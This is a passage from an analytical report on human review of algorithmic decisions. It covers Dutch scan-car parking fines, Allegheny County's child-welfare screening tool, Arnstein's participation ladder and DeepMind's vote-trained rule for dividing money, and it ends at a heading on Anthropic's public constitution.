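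The test needs to be fairly large. If an official catches 8 of 20 inserted errors, her true catch rate could plausibly be between about 19 and 64 per cent. If she catches 80 of 200, the range narrows to about 33 to 47 per cent. A small office could pool its reviewers' results, though it would then learn less about each person. The office must also remove the inserted errors before they affect anyone.

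The Parliament Magazine argues that the AI Act should require tests of oversight. The main obstacle is that, as *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* points out, proper experiments take considerable resources and would have to cover many different workplaces. Regulators could limit the tests to high-stakes systems, as Green would.

An agency can also send reviewers only the cases that the algorithm is most likely to get wrong. Suppose the algorithm marks 200 of its 1,000 decisions as uncertain, and these contain 35 of the 50 errors. The official from the first example reviews only those 200. She corrects 14 errors and wrongly changes about 8 of the 165 right decisions, so the number of errors falls from 50 to about 44. Review now helps, although her ability is the same as before. This method works only if the algorithm's uncertainty is a good guide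 to its errors, and it leaves 800 people with a decision that no human has seen. In Europe, Article 22 of the GDPR would apply to those decisions if they had significant effects.

Kasneci and Kasneci recommend that the person approving an important decision explain it in her own words. This makes it harder to approve decisions without thinking, though a hurried official could paraphrase the AI's reasons. The EU Policy Lab suggests giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases, along with clear rules on when to override the AI. An official who learned that she reversed far more recommendations in favour of Germans than of Italians could ask herself why.

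Other proposals rely less on the individual reviewer. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) describes legal scholar Nicholson Price's argument that regulators should test how medical AI performs with minimal oversight by clinicians. Experts would audit random samples of its work after it reached the market. A system that is safe without constant supervision could help clinics with too few specialists to supervise it. A random sample can also reveal a decline in performance that no individual physician would notice, but it does not help a patient whose case falls outside the sample.

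Relins and Birks recommend that police forces use a narrow tool whenever one can do the job, and record their reasons if they choose a general-purpose model instead. They want forces to pause operational use of general-purpose AI until researchers have developed ways to evaluate it for specific policing tasks. They fear that once a force has spent the money and its staff depend on the system, managers will struggle to withdraw it, whatever the evaluations show.

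## Human review of parking fines in the Netherlands

Dutch parking enforcement relies on human review on a far larger scale than any laboratory experiment. "Scan cars" fitted with cameras find vehicles whose drivers seem not to have paid, and a person decides whether to impose a fine. Municipalities cancel about one fine in ten after an objection, according to *Inzet van scanauto's voor parkeerhandhaving* (2026), a study by the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority. The study is based mainly on a survey of nine unnamed municipalities that use scan cars. The authority also spoke to suppliers, ombudsmen and an interest group, but it did not investigate whether any municipality had broken the law.

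### From a scan to a fine

Dutch drivers now usually pay for parking by registering their number plate, often in a phone app. A municipality can therefore check payment from a photograph, without looking for a ticket behind the windscreen. Suppose a man drives his mother, who has a disability permit, to a city where permit holders park free. He gets a fine in six steps:

1. The municipality decides which streets to check. Some municipalities use software that sends the car more often to streets where few drivers pay, but enforcement staff choose the exact route.
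2. The scan car passes and photographs the son's car. Software reads the number plate and blurs any passers-by.
3. The system looks for the plate in the National Parking Register, which holds permits and payments. If it found a valid entry, it would delete the photographs. It finds none, because the mother's permit is a paper card that belongs to her and not to the car.
4. A parking officer looks at the photographs and decides whether to impose a fine.
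5. The officer clicks a button to issue the fine. Legally, it is a demand for the unpaid parking tax plus costs of up to €78.80.
6. The son learns of the fine days later, by post or through the government's digital mailbox. He can object to the municipality and, if it rejects his objection, go to court.

The authority warns that using past fines to plan routes could concentrate checks in certain neighbourhoods and lead to indirect discrimination. Suppliers answer that their software also sets a minimum number of checks for each district. This gives the municipality recent data from every district, though some may still get many more checks than others.

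The nine municipalities organise the officer's decision in three ways. In four, officers decide entirely from an office. In three, they can send a colleague to the car when unsure, and in two, an officer always goes to the car before imposing a fine. An appendix to the study divides the same municipalities differently, into five that decide remotely and four that send someone in unclear cases.

### How many fines are wrong

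The surveyed municipalities imposed about 1.2 million fines in 2024. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens scaled up the survey figures by population to the country's 40 largest municipalities, assuming that these are mostly the ones with scan cars. It took the number of scans from other sources.

| | Estimate per year |
|---|---|
| Scans | 250 to 375 million |
| Fines | 3 to 5 million |
| Objections | 500,000 to 750,000 |
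| Successful objections | 300,000 to 450,000 |

Successful objections therefore overturn about 10 per cent of fines. The authority expects the true share of unjustified fines to be higher, because some people pay a wrong fine without objecting:

*share of fines that are wrong = share overturned + (share uncontested × error rate among uncontested fines)*

About five fines in six go uncontested. If 5 per cent of those were wrong, the error rate for all fines would be about 14 per cent, and if 10 per cent were wrong, it would be about 18 per cent. Nobody knows the real error rate among uncontested fines, and the authority points out that a municipality can learn it only by investigating a sample.

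Newspapers, including DutchNews in *Technology gets parking fines wrong in one in 10 cases* (2026), reported half a million wrong fines a year. This is 10 per cent of the highest estimate of total fines, 5 million. Applying the same percentage to the lowest estimate gives 300,000. DutchNews also reports that only 40 to 62 per cent of motorists persist and get their fine annulled. This is probably the success rate among people who object, which is about 60 per cent in the authority's national estimates. It cannot be the rate among everyone who receives a fine, since objections overturn only about one fine in ten.

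The 10 per cent may also include some correct fines, since a few municipalities' figures for successful objections include fines that officials cancelled because of other circumstances. The survey is also a weak basis for estimating a national total, because fines per 100 inhabitants ranged from about 5 in one municipality to 80 in another.

The authority admits that its data are too incomplete to show whether scan cars make more mistakes than officers on foot, yet it concludes that the cars have sharply increased the share of unjustified fines. The data support only a weaker conclusion, that more checks produce more wrong fines in total if the error rate stays the same.

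### Why reviewers miss the errors

The officer who fines the son may be unable to tell that the fine is wrong. The scan car takes photographs as it passes, and the permit behind the windscreen may not be visible in them. An officer on foot could walk around the parked car and look for the permit.

Loading and unloading cause similar mistakes. A photograph might show a locked car with nobody near it because the driver has just carried a box into a shop. An officer in the street could wait a minute and see the driver return. Drivers waiting to pick up a passenger also receive unjustified fines.

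Reviewers can spot some errors from the photograph. If a dent makes the software misread a number plate, the register may describe a red Volkswagen while the photograph shows a blue Ford. One supplier therefore gives reviewers the make and colour registered for the plate. But the photograph can't show reviewers that a payment is missing from the register because of a technical fault. To guard against this, some parking companies do a "night run", in which they check the register again after its systems have had time to update.

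The authority also blames automation bias, saying that officers who trust the scan car may forget how little information it gives them. It did not test how often this happens. Many of the errors would remain even without this bias, because reviewers cannot detect a permit that the photograph does not show.

The 10 per cent measures only the errors that got past the reviewers and does not show how many they caught.

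### The reviewers' time, information and authority

Employers set no time limit for each decision, but the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens cites a report by the Amsterdam broadcaster AT5 that officers assess dozens of images a minute. At 24 images a minute, an officer would spend 2.5 seconds on each. Officers usually see several photographs of a car. With four per case, an officer would have ten seconds to decide, about a tenth of the bank employee's 96 seconds.

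The scan cars alone do not explain this pace. One supplier claims a car can check 1,200 vehicles an hour. If one scan in 75 leads to a fine, as the authority estimates, that makes 16 fines an hour. An officer reviewing only one car's output would have nearly four minutes for each fine. Officers probably work faster because they cover several cars or have to reject many other cases. The authority warns that an organisation's emphasis on efficiency can weaken human review.

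Besides the photographs and the plate, officers often see the car's earlier fines and parking history. A sudden series of fines can point to a mistake, such as a permit that the municipality has linked to an old number plate. In municipalities that work entirely from an office, however, the officer can only impose a fine or decline to. She cannot investigate the scan car's finding, whereas an officer who goes to the car can at least look through the windscreen.

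### The Dutch guidance on meaningful human intervention

In July 2025 the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens published guidance for organisations on setting up meaningful human intervention, which it announced in *Better decision-making with AI* (2025). According to Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025), such intervention should help organisations decide carefully and prevent unintended exclusion or discrimination. The authority had first consulted public bodies, companies and academics. Its summary of the replies, *Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025), records a worry that reviewers would end up responsible for the whole process, a problem that resembles Elish's moral crumple zone.

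A month later, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens applied the guidance to the Dutch tax office, which uses more than 100 tools to select cases for closer attention. The office reported human intervention for more than three-quarters of those tools. The authority replied in its *Toelichting op het verzoek om een plan te maken* (2025) that the office must still assess whether that intervention is meaningful, for example because an employee properly checks the tax return by hand. The GDPR's restrictions on solely automated decisions apply unless it is.

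The parking process meets some of the usual conditions for meaningful human involvement better than others. Officers have the power to refuse a fine. The study does not assess their competence, though it recommends that municipalities teach them about the limits of AI. Officers have little time, and those who decide remotely lack information about the exceptions they are supposed to notice. The municipalities that always send an officer to the car come closest to meeting all the conditions, although the authority does not report whether they make fewer mistakes.

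The authority has not said whether looking at a photograph for a few seconds counts as meaningful human review. It has said more generally, citing its guidance, that human review of one part of a process cannot fix defects in the rest. The officer cannot correct a faulty register or link a paper permit to a number plate. Since 2024 permit holders have been able to link their permit to up to three number plates in an app, but they need a digital identity and some skill with a phone to do so.

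### The municipalities' case and the government's answer

Municipalities charge for parking to keep some cars out of busy areas and make those areas more pleasant to live in. This works only if drivers expect to be caught when they do not pay, and a scan car checks many more vehicles than an officer on foot. Municipalities may not legally collect more in fines than enforcement costs. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens accepts that scan cars often work efficiently.

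Municipalities also point to the accuracy of the software that reads number plates. The authority considers this the wrong measure. In its illustration, one scan in 1,000 leads to a fine that the driver gets overturned, and another to an equally wrong fine that the driver never contests. The process then errs in only 0.2 per cent of scans. With 370 million scans a year, however, that makes about 750,000 wrong fines, or 15 per cent of the total if there are 5 million. The authority wants municipalities to track this second percentage, the false discovery rate:

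*false discovery rate = wrong fines ÷ all fines*

On the day the newspapers reported the study, Schilder (2026), a member of the Tweede Kamer, asked the government in *Vragen van het lid Schilder (Groep Markuszower)* whether it should make prior human review compulsory. Interior minister Heerma (2026) replied in June, in *Beantwoording Kamervragen van het lid Schilder (Groep Markuszower)*, that the municipalities in the study already had such review, and that it therefore does not rule out errors. He is right, but he does not consider whether a better kind of review, such as a visit to the car, would prevent more errors.

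Heerma announced no national measures. He said that municipalities are responsible for their own parking enforcement and that he did not know which of them used scan cars. His civil servants had recommended this position in a memo, *Beantwoording Kamervragen over inzet scanauto's door gemeenten* (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, 2026), which describes scan cars as a local matter that the cabinet should not judge.

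This leaves municipal councils to hold the enforcers to account. The authority advises councillors to ask about audits and the terms of contracts with parking companies. Only one of the nine municipalities reported both an internal and an external audit of its scan cars. Some municipalities are improving their procedures without national rules, and in 2025 a few began suspending payment while they consider an objection.

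### What the right to object adds

An objection can supply the information that the photographs lack. The son can send a copy of his mother's permit, and if the municipality accepts it, he owes nothing and gets back anything he has paid. Heerma relies heavily on this right to object, which everyone who receives a fine has and can exercise on paper. About 60 per cent of objections succeed, so the right clearly corrects many errors.

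But it also transfers work from the municipality to the driver. Suppose an objection takes an hour to prepare and a visit to a car takes an officer ten minutes. For every 100 fines, about 16 drivers object, which would take them about 16 hours in total. Visiting all 100 cars would take officers about 17 hours. The municipality pays for officers' visits, while drivers prepare objections in their own time, including drivers who did nothing wrong. The municipality must also spend time answering the objections.

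Drivers may not know what to object to. The nine municipalities did not mention the scan car in their fines, and only one told drivers that they could see the photographs if they objected. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens wants the letter announcing the fine to explain how the system established that nobody had paid and what part a human played in the decision.

Others never see the fine. The authority cites a report by the broadcaster NOS that people who receive fines only through the digital mailbox are twice as likely to get a payment reminder. About 2.5 million people in the Netherlands have low literacy, and many also have limited digital skills. They can object by letter, as Heerma says, but they must first understand the fine and the procedure.

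In seven of the nine municipalities the authority surveyed, drivers still had to pay a fine while objecting to it. The payment periods given in the study range from 14 to 30 days. Someone who cannot afford to pay may therefore face extra charges before the municipality admits its mistake. One large city can clamp the car of a driver with more than five unpaid fines. The driver must then pay everything within 24 hours, plus €158 for removing the clamp, or the city tows the car for another €461.

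Because fines arrive with a delay, a scan car can return several times before the driver knows anything is wrong. One person received nine unjustified fines and a wheel clamp after a municipality failed to record a new number plate properly. The driver had to object to every fine, although all nine came from the same mistake.

The company that imposed the fine may also decide the objection. Six of the nine municipalities outsource parking checks, collection and objections, and sometimes one company does all three. The municipality remains legally responsible, and drivers can still go to court, but few are likely to do so over €80. The authority found that some errors recurred for years despite repeated objections, so municipalities evidently do not always use objections to correct the process.

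Five of the nine municipalities have automatic "circuit breakers" that limit the number of fines for one car or alert staff when fines accumulate, without anyone having to object. One municipality allows only one fine a day, and another has an employee follow a special procedure from the third fine on. One large city allows up to five a day, so a driver could receive 15 in three days. A strict limit would have spared the driver with the new number plate most of the nine fines, but it would not have prevented the son's first fine.

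## Child-welfare screening in Allegheny County

Unlike most reviewers in the experiments, staff at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, were less likely to follow a risk score when a technical fault had made it wrong. They knew what the caller had alleged and could look up the family's records, whereas a Dutch parking officer may have only photographs. Their work is the strongest evidence that human review can correct an algorithm, and an exception to Green's wider conclusion that people cannot reliably do so.

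### How the tool scores a family

The county, which includes Pittsburgh, introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016. When somebody reports a concern about a child, a call screener decides whether the county should investigate. State law requires an investigation if the report alleges physical or sexual abuse. The tool covers most other reports, such as those about neglect, truancy or a parent's drug use.

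The screening tool's developers used nearly 77,000 earlier reports and about 800 pieces of administrative data, according to a research summary by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024). The first version used families' child-welfare and criminal records, their use of public mental health services and public assistance, and demographic data. One of its two models estimated the chance of another report within two years if the county dismissed the current one. The other estimated the chance that the child would enter foster care within two years if the county investigated.

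Each model gave every child a score from 1 to 20, and the screener saw the highest score in the family. If an older child scored 12 for the risk of another report and 18 for the risk of foster care, and a younger child scored 9 and 6, the screener saw 18. Large families were more likely to get a high score because each additional child could raise it.

A foster-care score of 18 or more for any child produced a "mandatory screen-in" flag. The county could dismiss a flagged report only if a supervisor approved the dismissal and recorded the reasons. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) calculate in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* that supervisors dismissed the reports of 21 per cent of flagged children.

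The county has since removed the model that predicted whether a child would be reported again, because a high score could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect. The second version of the tool, introduced in late 2018, also stopped using public assistance data and added birth records. Under the rules the county described in 2024, the screener sees a "high-risk protocol" label instead of a number if the score is 18 to 20 and a child under 16 lives in the household. A "low-risk protocol" label appears if the score is 12 or less and every child is at least seven. The software selects investigation by default for high-risk cases and dismissal for low-risk ones, and a supervisor can change either decision.

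### A fault that showed workers the wrong scores

For more than a year after the launch, some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the calculation could miss a parent's criminal record or earlier contact with the child-welfare system. The county later worked out what the scores should have been. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used the two sets of scores as a natural experiment. The error had created a comparison that researchers could not ethically arrange, because they would have had to deliberately give screeners false scores for children who might be in danger.

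The researchers excluded reports that the county had to investigate by law and those about families already under investigation, which left 11,802 reports from before and after the launch. They first checked whether workers used the tool at all, because workers who ignored every score would also have ignored the wrong ones. The county investigated about 45 per cent of reports in both periods, but among reports that qualified for a flag on the corrected scores, the share it investigated rose from 58 to 71 per cent after the launch.

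They then compared families who had the same score on the screen. For example, two families might both show 12, though one should have had 17 because the software had missed several earlier reports. Among families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose score was too low and about 30 per cent of the rest. Workers who relied on the score alone would have investigated both groups equally often.

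The investigations suggest that these choices were sensible. More than half of the investigated families whose displayed score was too low later received county services, compared with 15 per cent of the others in the same range. The investigators do not see the score, so it could not have influenced them directly.

Workers were less successful when the score was too high. They investigated 66 per cent of all reports with a flag on the screen and 57 per cent of those flagged in error. On the sensitivity scale from signal detection theory, this is a difference of only about 0.25, compared with 1.39 for the imaginary official who reviewed 1,000 decisions. But investigating a wrongly flagged family was not always a mistake, because the correct score might still have been 16 and the allegation serious.

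A false zero changes a family's data only if the family has something on record, so the families whose scores were too low probably had longer histories than others. In a later paper with the same main title, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) compared reports with the same corrected score, adjusting for the type of allegation, the worker and the month. Where no flag was involved, the odds of an investigation were about 1.7 times as high when the displayed score was too low. A falsely low score is unlikely to make a worker more concerned, so these families must have differed in ways that the corrected score did not capture.

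The corrected scores may also include facts that staff learned later, such as who was responsible for the harm. An investigation could then raise the "correct" score and make it look as if the worker had spotted an error. The researchers think such changes had less effect than the false zeros. They also found a slight automation bias when dismissing a report required a supervisor's approval, but they conclude that workers overrode the tool appropriately in most cases.

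Some of the workers' resistance to errors may have come from giving the score little weight. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of caseworkers discussing families. The caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores but disregarded those in the middle, and seldom changed a decision to match a score. When they disagreed with the algorithm, they said it overemphasised the past and lacked information about the family's situation. Among families who should have been flagged, Allegheny County workers investigated about the same share whatever score appeared on the screen. This protected those families from the fault, but also suggests that the displayed score had little influence on those decisions.

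### The racial gap in investigations

Cheng and colleagues estimated what would have happened if the county had let the tool decide alone, with every report scoring 15 or more, the range the software labelled high risk, being investigated. The county would have investigated 71 per cent of the Black children and 51 per cent of the white children whose reports it was free to dismiss. Workers using the tool investigated 62 and 53 per cent respectively, a gap of 9 percentage points instead of 20.

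The county then told the researchers that some of their data contained errors and sent a new set. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, repeated the calculations and reached the same main conclusion:

| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap in percentage points |
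|---|---|---|---|
| Workers, before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| The tool alone, at 15 or more | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| The tool alone, flagged reports only | 32.5% | 20.8% | 11.7 |

The third row depends on a hypothetical policy that the county says it never intended to adopt. Cheng and colleagues chose 15 partly because it would have led to about as many investigations as the workers' decisions, but in the corrected data it would have led to many more. This does not explain the whole difference, since the last row shows that the gap would still have been larger than the workers' gap if the county had investigated only flagged families.

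The first two rows make the combination of worker and tool look less effective, because the gap was almost the same before the tool existed. Workers kept the algorithm from widening the gap but did little to reduce the gap in their own decisions. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that a smaller gap is not necessarily fairer, because children in one group may have a greater need for help.

The researchers observed and interviewed nine screeners and four supervisors in 2021 to find out how workers narrowed the gap. The workers said they considered everything they knew about a family and allowed for the tool's limitations. In the original data, workers dismissed reports about 22 per cent of Black children whom the tool alone would have selected, but also investigated 13 per cent whom it would have passed over, so they were not simply favouring one group.

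This explanation is plausible, but the interviews took place at least three years after the decisions, by which time the county was using a later version of the tool. The researchers had also shown the workers figures on racial disparities before asking how they made fair decisions. The workers may therefore have described what they considered good practice as well as what they had done.

Later evaluations are more favourable to the tool itself. According to the county's research summary, Rittenhouse and colleagues found that it reduced the racial gap in investigations by 46 per cent, and by more among the highest-risk families. Those figures also cover a later version of the tool and later rules, so they do not necessarily contradict the table. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment with a child-protection algorithm, also found that access to the score reduced racial disparities in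 investigations of low-risk children.

### Conditions that may have made review work

Based on their analysis and conversations with county staff, De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that several of the workers' conditions probably helped, though they could not change the conditions one at a time to see which mattered.

The screeners had information from sources other than the tool. If the tool missed a father's earlier contact with the child-welfare system, they could still find it in the county's records. They also had the caller's account, which the tool did not use. Participants in most laboratory experiments had no such independent information.

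They had also made decisions without a score, and the county had trained them to read and interpret the records before the tool existed, so they knew what to look for when a score seemed wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues question whether people hired after the launch would do as well. Their question matters more a decade later, because a screener who joined in 2020 has never done the job without the tool.

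Workers also needed time, because access to the records would have been little use to someone who had to decide in ten seconds. Together, the county's screening staff make more than 80 decisions a day. Showing workers only a number may also have helped. With a list of reasons, they might have spotted the false zeros, but they might also have thought they didn't need to check the records.

The order of the work encouraged screeners to judge independently. Cheng and colleagues report that the screener gathered information, assessed the danger to the child and made a recommendation before running the tool. A supervisor then reviewed the report and the score and made the final decision. The physicians in the heart-sound trial did no better when they decided first, but they had only a recording and an image to interpret, while a screener could use that stage to find facts the algorithm lacked.

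Finally, workers were used to exercising discretion and had the authority to disagree. But in interviews described in the county's summary, some screeners said they felt pressure to follow the tool or were reluctant to do the extra work that disagreeing required. Screeners did not know which data the tool used or how it weighed them, and some ran it again with slightly different information to find out. The newer default settings could increase the pressure, because the software selects an answer before the supervisor considers the report.

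### Whether the county investigated the right families

The study of the fault compared the score the tool displayed with the score it should have displayed. This comparison could not establish whether the correct score was a good guide to which children were in danger. The tool predicts removal from the home, which depends on what officials and judges decide as well as on what happens to the child.

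The county's decisions also affect the outcomes that researchers use to judge them. Suppose two families are identical. The county investigates one, finds a serious problem and places the child in foster care. It dismisses the report about the other, and nobody reports that family again. Cheng and colleagues would have to count both decisions as accurate, although one must have been wrong. They acknowledge that their data cannot show what would have happened if the county had made the opposite choice.

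Correcting the data also reversed their accuracy results. In the original data, the tool alone would have been right for 51 per cent of children, and the workers were right for 46.5 per cent. In the corrected data, the figures were 48.4 and 50.4 per cent. Stapleton and colleagues therefore withdrew any clear claim about which was more accurate. They also doubt that the comparison is fair, because the workers were not trying to predict the same outcomes as the tool. For example, a screener may investigate because a small child is alone tonight, even if the family is unlikely to lose the child within two years.

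A county summary, *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2024), describes a second evaluation by researchers at Stanford University, who compared reports from before the tool with reports from October 2019 to March 2021. The county investigated more high-risk and fewer low-risk families in the later period, and fewer investigations led to a child's removal within six months. The evaluators adjusted for many differences between the periods, but the later one included the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, and the county had also changed other policies. The share of investigations that led to services fell by 20 per cent, and by almost as much in cases the law required the county to investigate, where the tool played no part. The county therefore attributes this decline to its other policies.

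### The county's accountability measures

Allegheny County has published far more about its tool than Northpointe did about COMPAS. After a public call for proposals in 2014, it commissioned the tool from a university team instead of buying a private product. The documentation lists all of the first version's variables. The county also held community meetings and gave outside researchers access to data and staff. De-Arteaga and colleagues praise the county for disclosing the fault, which other organisations might have kept to themselves.

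Before launching the tool, the county asked two academics to review its ethics: Tim Dare, a philosopher at the University of Auckland, where one of the tool's developers also worked, and Eileen Gambrill, a professor of child and family studies at Berkeley. According to the county's page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, the reviewers found the tool appropriate, particularly because it was more accurate than the alternatives. They argued that not using the most accurate method would itself raise ethical problems. The county published the review with its response, and later published evaluations by a consulting firm and by Stanford researchers.

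These measures made it possible to find errors in the tool and in research about it. Outside researchers could study the false scores only because they had the county's data. The measures come closer to what Green wants than New York's hiring audits do, because the evaluators studied how workers used the tool as well as its output. But the county chose and paid the official evaluators, and there is no binding vote by residents in its accounts of the process. In Bovens's terms, the county explained itself to several audiences, but the reviewers and the people at its meetings could not impose consequences.

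A parent has fewer opportunities to challenge the tool than an outside researcher. The county does not share the score beyond call screening, so a parent under investigation cannot use it to find out whether a mistake in the records contributed to the investigation. The supervisor can correct the decision before the investigation begins, but only with information the county already has.

### Objections to the tool itself

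The political scientist Virginia Eubanks criticised the tool in her 2018 book *Automating Inequality*. Her main objection was that the county's records show when a family uses public services but not when a wealthier family pays for a private therapist or drug clinic, so the tool may treat signs of poverty as signs of danger. She also worried that the tool might one day replace workers' judgement.

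The county replied in January 2018 that her account contained many inaccuracies. It maintains that the tool supports professional judgement and does not replace it, and the studies of overrides support this claim. The second version of the tool removed public assistance data, which addressed part of the objection about poverty, but the county still uses records from other public services. Even a careful reviewer who allows for misleading records cannot see the records that are missing for wealthier families.

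In 2023 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) published its own analysis of the tool. *Incident 502*, an entry in a database of AI incidents, reports that the analysis found higher investigation rates for Black families and higher risk scores for households with disabled residents. The county answers the first point with the later evaluations, which found that racial gaps became smaller after it introduced the tool. Both findings can be true, because a gap can shrink without disappearing. The comparison over time does not address the disability finding, which is about what raises a family's score.

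Parents, lawyers, social workers and charity staff raised broader objections in seven discussion groups with 35 participants. They thought such tools extended surveillance and made child-welfare agencies more punitive. Some wanted the county to give the money to families instead, and they asked that affected families have more say. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services replies that the concerns "did not appear justified" and that participants had not seen the evidence about smaller racial gaps.

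That evidence is relevant to their complaint about racism, but not to whether the county should spend money on scoring families or on helping them. The ethics reviewers compared the tool with other ways of screening reports, while some parents objected to the investigations themselves. A more accurate tool or a better reviewer would not settle that disagreement. The county could have given families a binding part in the decision before it adopted the tool.

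### The tool in 2025 and 2026

The county was still using the tool in October 2026, ten years after its launch, and had advised other places considering similar systems. The county says on its current page that staff use the score alongside their experience to decide whether to investigate, offer services or choose a less intrusive form of support.

The objection about disability remains unresolved. *The Number That Knocks* (PMC Intelligence Desk, 2026), an advocacy newsletter that opposes such systems, reports that the tool has been under a federal disability-discrimination inquiry since 2022, with no public findings by July 2026. It also reports that the federal government invited child-welfare agencies to apply for up to ten grants of $400,000 to $600,000 to test predictive tools, including some for hotline decisions. To reproduce the conditions that helped Allegheny's first reviewers,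 an agency that copied the software would also need staff who could assess a family without a score, and would have to give them the time and records to do so.

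## Public votes on how AI systems should behave

Families in Allegheny County could attend meetings about the screening tool but had no binding vote on it. Between 2022 and 2025, the AI companies DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI collected votes or rankings from members of the public and used them to shape an AI system or its rules. Their projects concerned an economic game and general-purpose chatbots, not decisions about benefits or prison sentences, but they show what "democratic" can mean in practice when a company organises the vote.

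### Arnstein's ladder of participation

Sherry Arnstein, who had worked on citizen participation in American urban programmes, published "A Ladder of Citizen Participation" in 1969. The paper ranks eight types of participation by how much power participants have over the result.

| Group | Rungs, from highest to lowest | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Citizen power | Citizen control, delegated power, partnership | Residents run a programme, hold a majority or veto over it, or share decisions with officials |
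| Tokenism | Placation, consultation, informing | Residents get a few seats on a board, give their opinions or receive information, but officials decide |
| Non-participation | Therapy, manipulation | Officials try to change the residents' attitudes or use their names to show support |

The number of participants does not affect which rung a process is on. A housing office that surveys 5,000 tenants about a demolition and then decides for itself has consulted them, whereas ten elected tenants who can veto the demolition have delegated power.

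Pandey and Saxena (2026), in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, argue that technology designers later used the ladder as a guide to method and largely lost its political point, which was that a community needs authority independent of the institution. The ladder also measures only how much power people have, not how they use it. Tenants with a veto, for example, could keep poorer families out of the building.

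### DeepMind's vote-trained rule for sharing money

In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), Koster, Balaguer and colleagues trained a program to divide money in a way that people would vote for. Most of the researchers worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London.

Four people played an online game of ten rounds. At the start of each round one player received 10 coins, and the other three each received the same smaller or equal amount, from 2 to 10. Each player decided how many coins to put into a common fund and kept the rest. The game multiplied the fund by 1.6 and paid it back under one of several rules:

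- The strict egalitarian rule divides the fund equally.
- The libertarian rule returns 1.6 times whatever each player put in.
- The liberal egalitarian rule pays people according to the share of their own coins that they contributed, so a poor player who gives everything earns more than a rich player who gives half.

Suppose the rich player has 10 coins and contributes 5, while the other three have 2 each and contribute both. The fund is 11 coins, which grows to 17.6. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the contributed shares are 0.5, 1, 1 and 1, which add up to 3.5. The rich player receives 0.5 ÷ 3.5, or one seventh, of the fund, and each of the others receives two sevenths.

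| Rule | Paid to the rich player | Paid to each other player | Rich player's total, with the 5 coins kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 4.4 | 4.4 | 9.4 |
| Libertarian | 8 | 3.2 | 13 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 2.5 | 5 | 7.5 |

The three poorer players do best under the last rule, but the rich player would have ended with 10 coins if he had contributed nothing. If he stops contributing, the fund falls to 9.6 coins and the others get 3.2 each. *Deep mechanism design*, a 2025 paper on this line of research, describes the same dilemma between libertarian rules, which increase inequality and lose the votes of the poorer majority, and egalitarian rules, which discourage the richest player from contributing.

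Koster and colleagues searched for a better rule in three steps:

1. They used records of earlier games to train "virtual players", neural networks that imitated how people contributed.
2. They let a program try different ways of dividing the fund among the virtual players, and adjusted it over 10,000 rounds of training to win more of their votes against the liberal egalitarian rule, the strongest rival.
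3. They tested the trained rule on new human players, who played ten rounds under it and ten under a rival before voting for one of them.

The virtual players voted according to a formula based on what the researchers had learned from people's votes in pilot games:

*chance of voting for rule A = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−1.4 × d))*

Here *d* is the player's total payout under rule A minus the total under rule B, divided by the coins the player received each round. If *d* is 1, the chance is about 80 per cent. A player who received 2 coins a round needs 2 extra coins to reach that chance, while a player who received 10 needs 10. The program could therefore win the vote of each of the three poor players with a fifth of the extra coins it needed to win the rich player's.

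The trained rule resembled the liberal egalitarian one but paid almost nothing to anyone who contributed less than about half their coins. It won 66.2 per cent of votes against the strict egalitarian rule, 60.8 per cent against the libertarian rule and 54.5 per cent against the liberal egalitarian rule. Where inequality was greatest, it won 47.4 per cent against the liberal egalitarian rule, which is too close to half to show that players preferred either rule.

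Koster and colleagues also trained 61 former players for about an hour to divide the fund themselves, paying them £2 for each vote they won. New players preferred the program to these human referees by 62.4 per cent to 37.6 per cent. The referees had given too little to poorer players who contributed a large share of what they had.

### What a majority can do to a minority

Koster and colleagues found that a rule can't reliably win votes by taking everything from the rich player when the game continues. In the example round, dividing the whole fund among the other three players would give them 5.9 coins each instead of 5, and they could outvote the rich player three to one. But when the researchers trained a second program on virtual players who maximised their own earnings, it produced a rule that gave the rich player little of the fund. Human players in that position soon stopped contributing,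 so everyone earned less, and the original trained rule won 57.2 per cent of the votes between the two.

The rich player was protected because the others needed his money, but a poor minority would not have this protection. Suppose three players have 10 coins, one has 2, and all contribute everything. The fund grows from 32 coins to 51.2, and an equal division gives each player 12.8. The three richer players could vote to share the fund among themselves. Even if the poor player then contributed nothing, the fund would be 48 coins and each of the three would get 16, which is more than they get from an equal division. DeepMind's experiments did not include this case, because the player who differed from the rest was always the richest.

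People who depend on welfare are more like the poor player than the rich one, since they have little to withdraw. Koster and colleagues acknowledge that their method could favour a majority over a minority if people used it more generally. They suggest building protection for minorities into the program's objective, much as laws limit what an elected majority can do, but somebody would have to choose those protections before the vote.

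The players had some real power because their votes set the odds for the last four rounds. A rule with three of the four votes had a 75 per cent chance of being used. But the researchers chose the game, the coins and the rival rules, and the players had to work out each rule from experience because nobody explained it. No company or public body had to adopt the winning rule. Koster and colleagues present the method as a research tool and reject "AI government", in which software would make policy without human intervention.

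### Anthropic's public constitution for a chatbot

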